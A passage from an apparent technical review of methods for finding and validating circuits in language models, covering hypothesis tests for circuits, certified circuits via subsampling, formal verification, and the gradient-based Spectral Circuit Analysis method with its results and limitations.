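*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez et al., 2024) proposed statistical tests for a finished circuit. They check whether the circuit preserves the model's behaviour, whether the behaviour disappears without it, and whether it contains unnecessary edges. Less strict versions compare the circuit with random circuits. Circuits that researchers had built into small models met the criteria well, while circuits discovered in trained models met them to varying degrees.

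These tests require many extra runs but no new attribution method. Their main limitation is that they take the circuit as given, so two quite different circuits from two samples could both pass.

*Certified Circuits* (2026) deals with this instability by running a discovery method on many random subsamples of the data and keeping only the components that most of the runs select. A simple version shows how this can give a guarantee. Suppose each subsample includes any given prompt with a probability of 10%, and a component appears in the circuits from 90% of subsamples. If someone replaces four prompts, the chance that a subsample includes at least one of them is

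1 − 0.9⁴ = 0.34

The other subsamples are unaffected, so the component's share can fall by at most 34 percentage points, to 56%, which is still a majority. With five replacements, the share could fall to 49%, and the guarantee would no longer hold.

The guarantee covers small changes to the data set, not a new template that changes every prompt. It also doesn't show that the scores are accurate, since a method that always makes the same mistake would still get a certificate. Getting a certificate requires many discovery runs, each on fewer prompts than the full data set.

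*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) uses neural network verification software to prove that a circuit stays close to the model over a continuous range of inputs or patched values, which is a much stronger guarantee than good results on a sample. However, verification takes far more compute than running the model, and the experiments are on image models. Extending the proofs to large language models would be difficult, and a small continuous range around a prompt's vectors doesn't correspond to a set of paraphrases.

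### Paraphrases in place of contrasting prompts

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Patching*, try to make circuits less dependent on wording from the start. Their method, Spectral Circuit Analysis (SCA), needs no contrasting prompts to find a circuit. Unlike the other methods for scoring heads, it uses gradients with respect to the weights:

1. Write five paraphrases of each of 100 prompts. Compute the gradient of the task loss for each paraphrase and average the five.
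2. For each layer, collect the 100 averaged gradients for the attention heads. Use a singular value decomposition, a standard way to find the main directions in a set of vectors, to find the directions that account for 95% of their total squared size. Do the same for the MLP matrices.
3. Score each head or MLP matrix by multiplying two numbers. The first measures how closely the 100 gradients in that layer point the same way. The second measures how much of the main directions lies in that unit's own weights, adjusted for its size.

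The first number is the length of the average gradient after scaling every gradient to length 1. It is 1 if all the gradients point the same way and 0 if they cancel out. This number is the same for all heads in a layer, so the order of heads within a layer depends only on the second number.

Zhang and colleagues tested SCA on GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M by patching the highest-ranked heads and measuring how quickly the behaviour disappeared. On six tasks in GPT-2 small, SCA did about as well as EAP and EAP-IG, and on four of them it did better for circuits of up to ten heads. On IOI, SCA's top ten heads all belonged to the published 26-head circuit, as did EAP-IG's. Simpler scores from the same gradients, based on size or direction alone, did worse, so the decomposition contributes something.

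They also compared the main directions between tasks to find heads that serve only one task. Of the seven heads that SCA classed as specific to IOI, six were in the published circuit. Restoring the signal from this group raised the logit difference by 0.67 on IOI but didn't raise it on any of the other 11 tasks. This suggests that some heads are specific to a task, even though circuits that include whole MLP layers usually aren't.

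SCA still uses some contrasts. Its loss often compares a right answer with a wrong one, and the evaluation patches in activations from contrasting prompts. The scores are never negative, so they can't distinguish heads that support the right answer from heads that work against it. They are also not estimates of Δ. Memory is another obstacle on large models. Storing 100 gradients takes about 28 gigabytes for GPT-2 small and would take over a terabyte for Llama-3.1-8B, unless one recomputes them a few layers at a time.

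The more basic problem is that SCA treats differences between paraphrases as noise. If the model uses one mechanism for all five paraphrases and the differences are random, averaging reduces them by a factor of √5, or about 2.2. But if the model uses one set of heads for some paraphrases and another set for the rest, as the results on templates suggest, SCA could give both sets high scores as if they formed a single circuit. Comparing the five gradients before averaging would help show which is happening.
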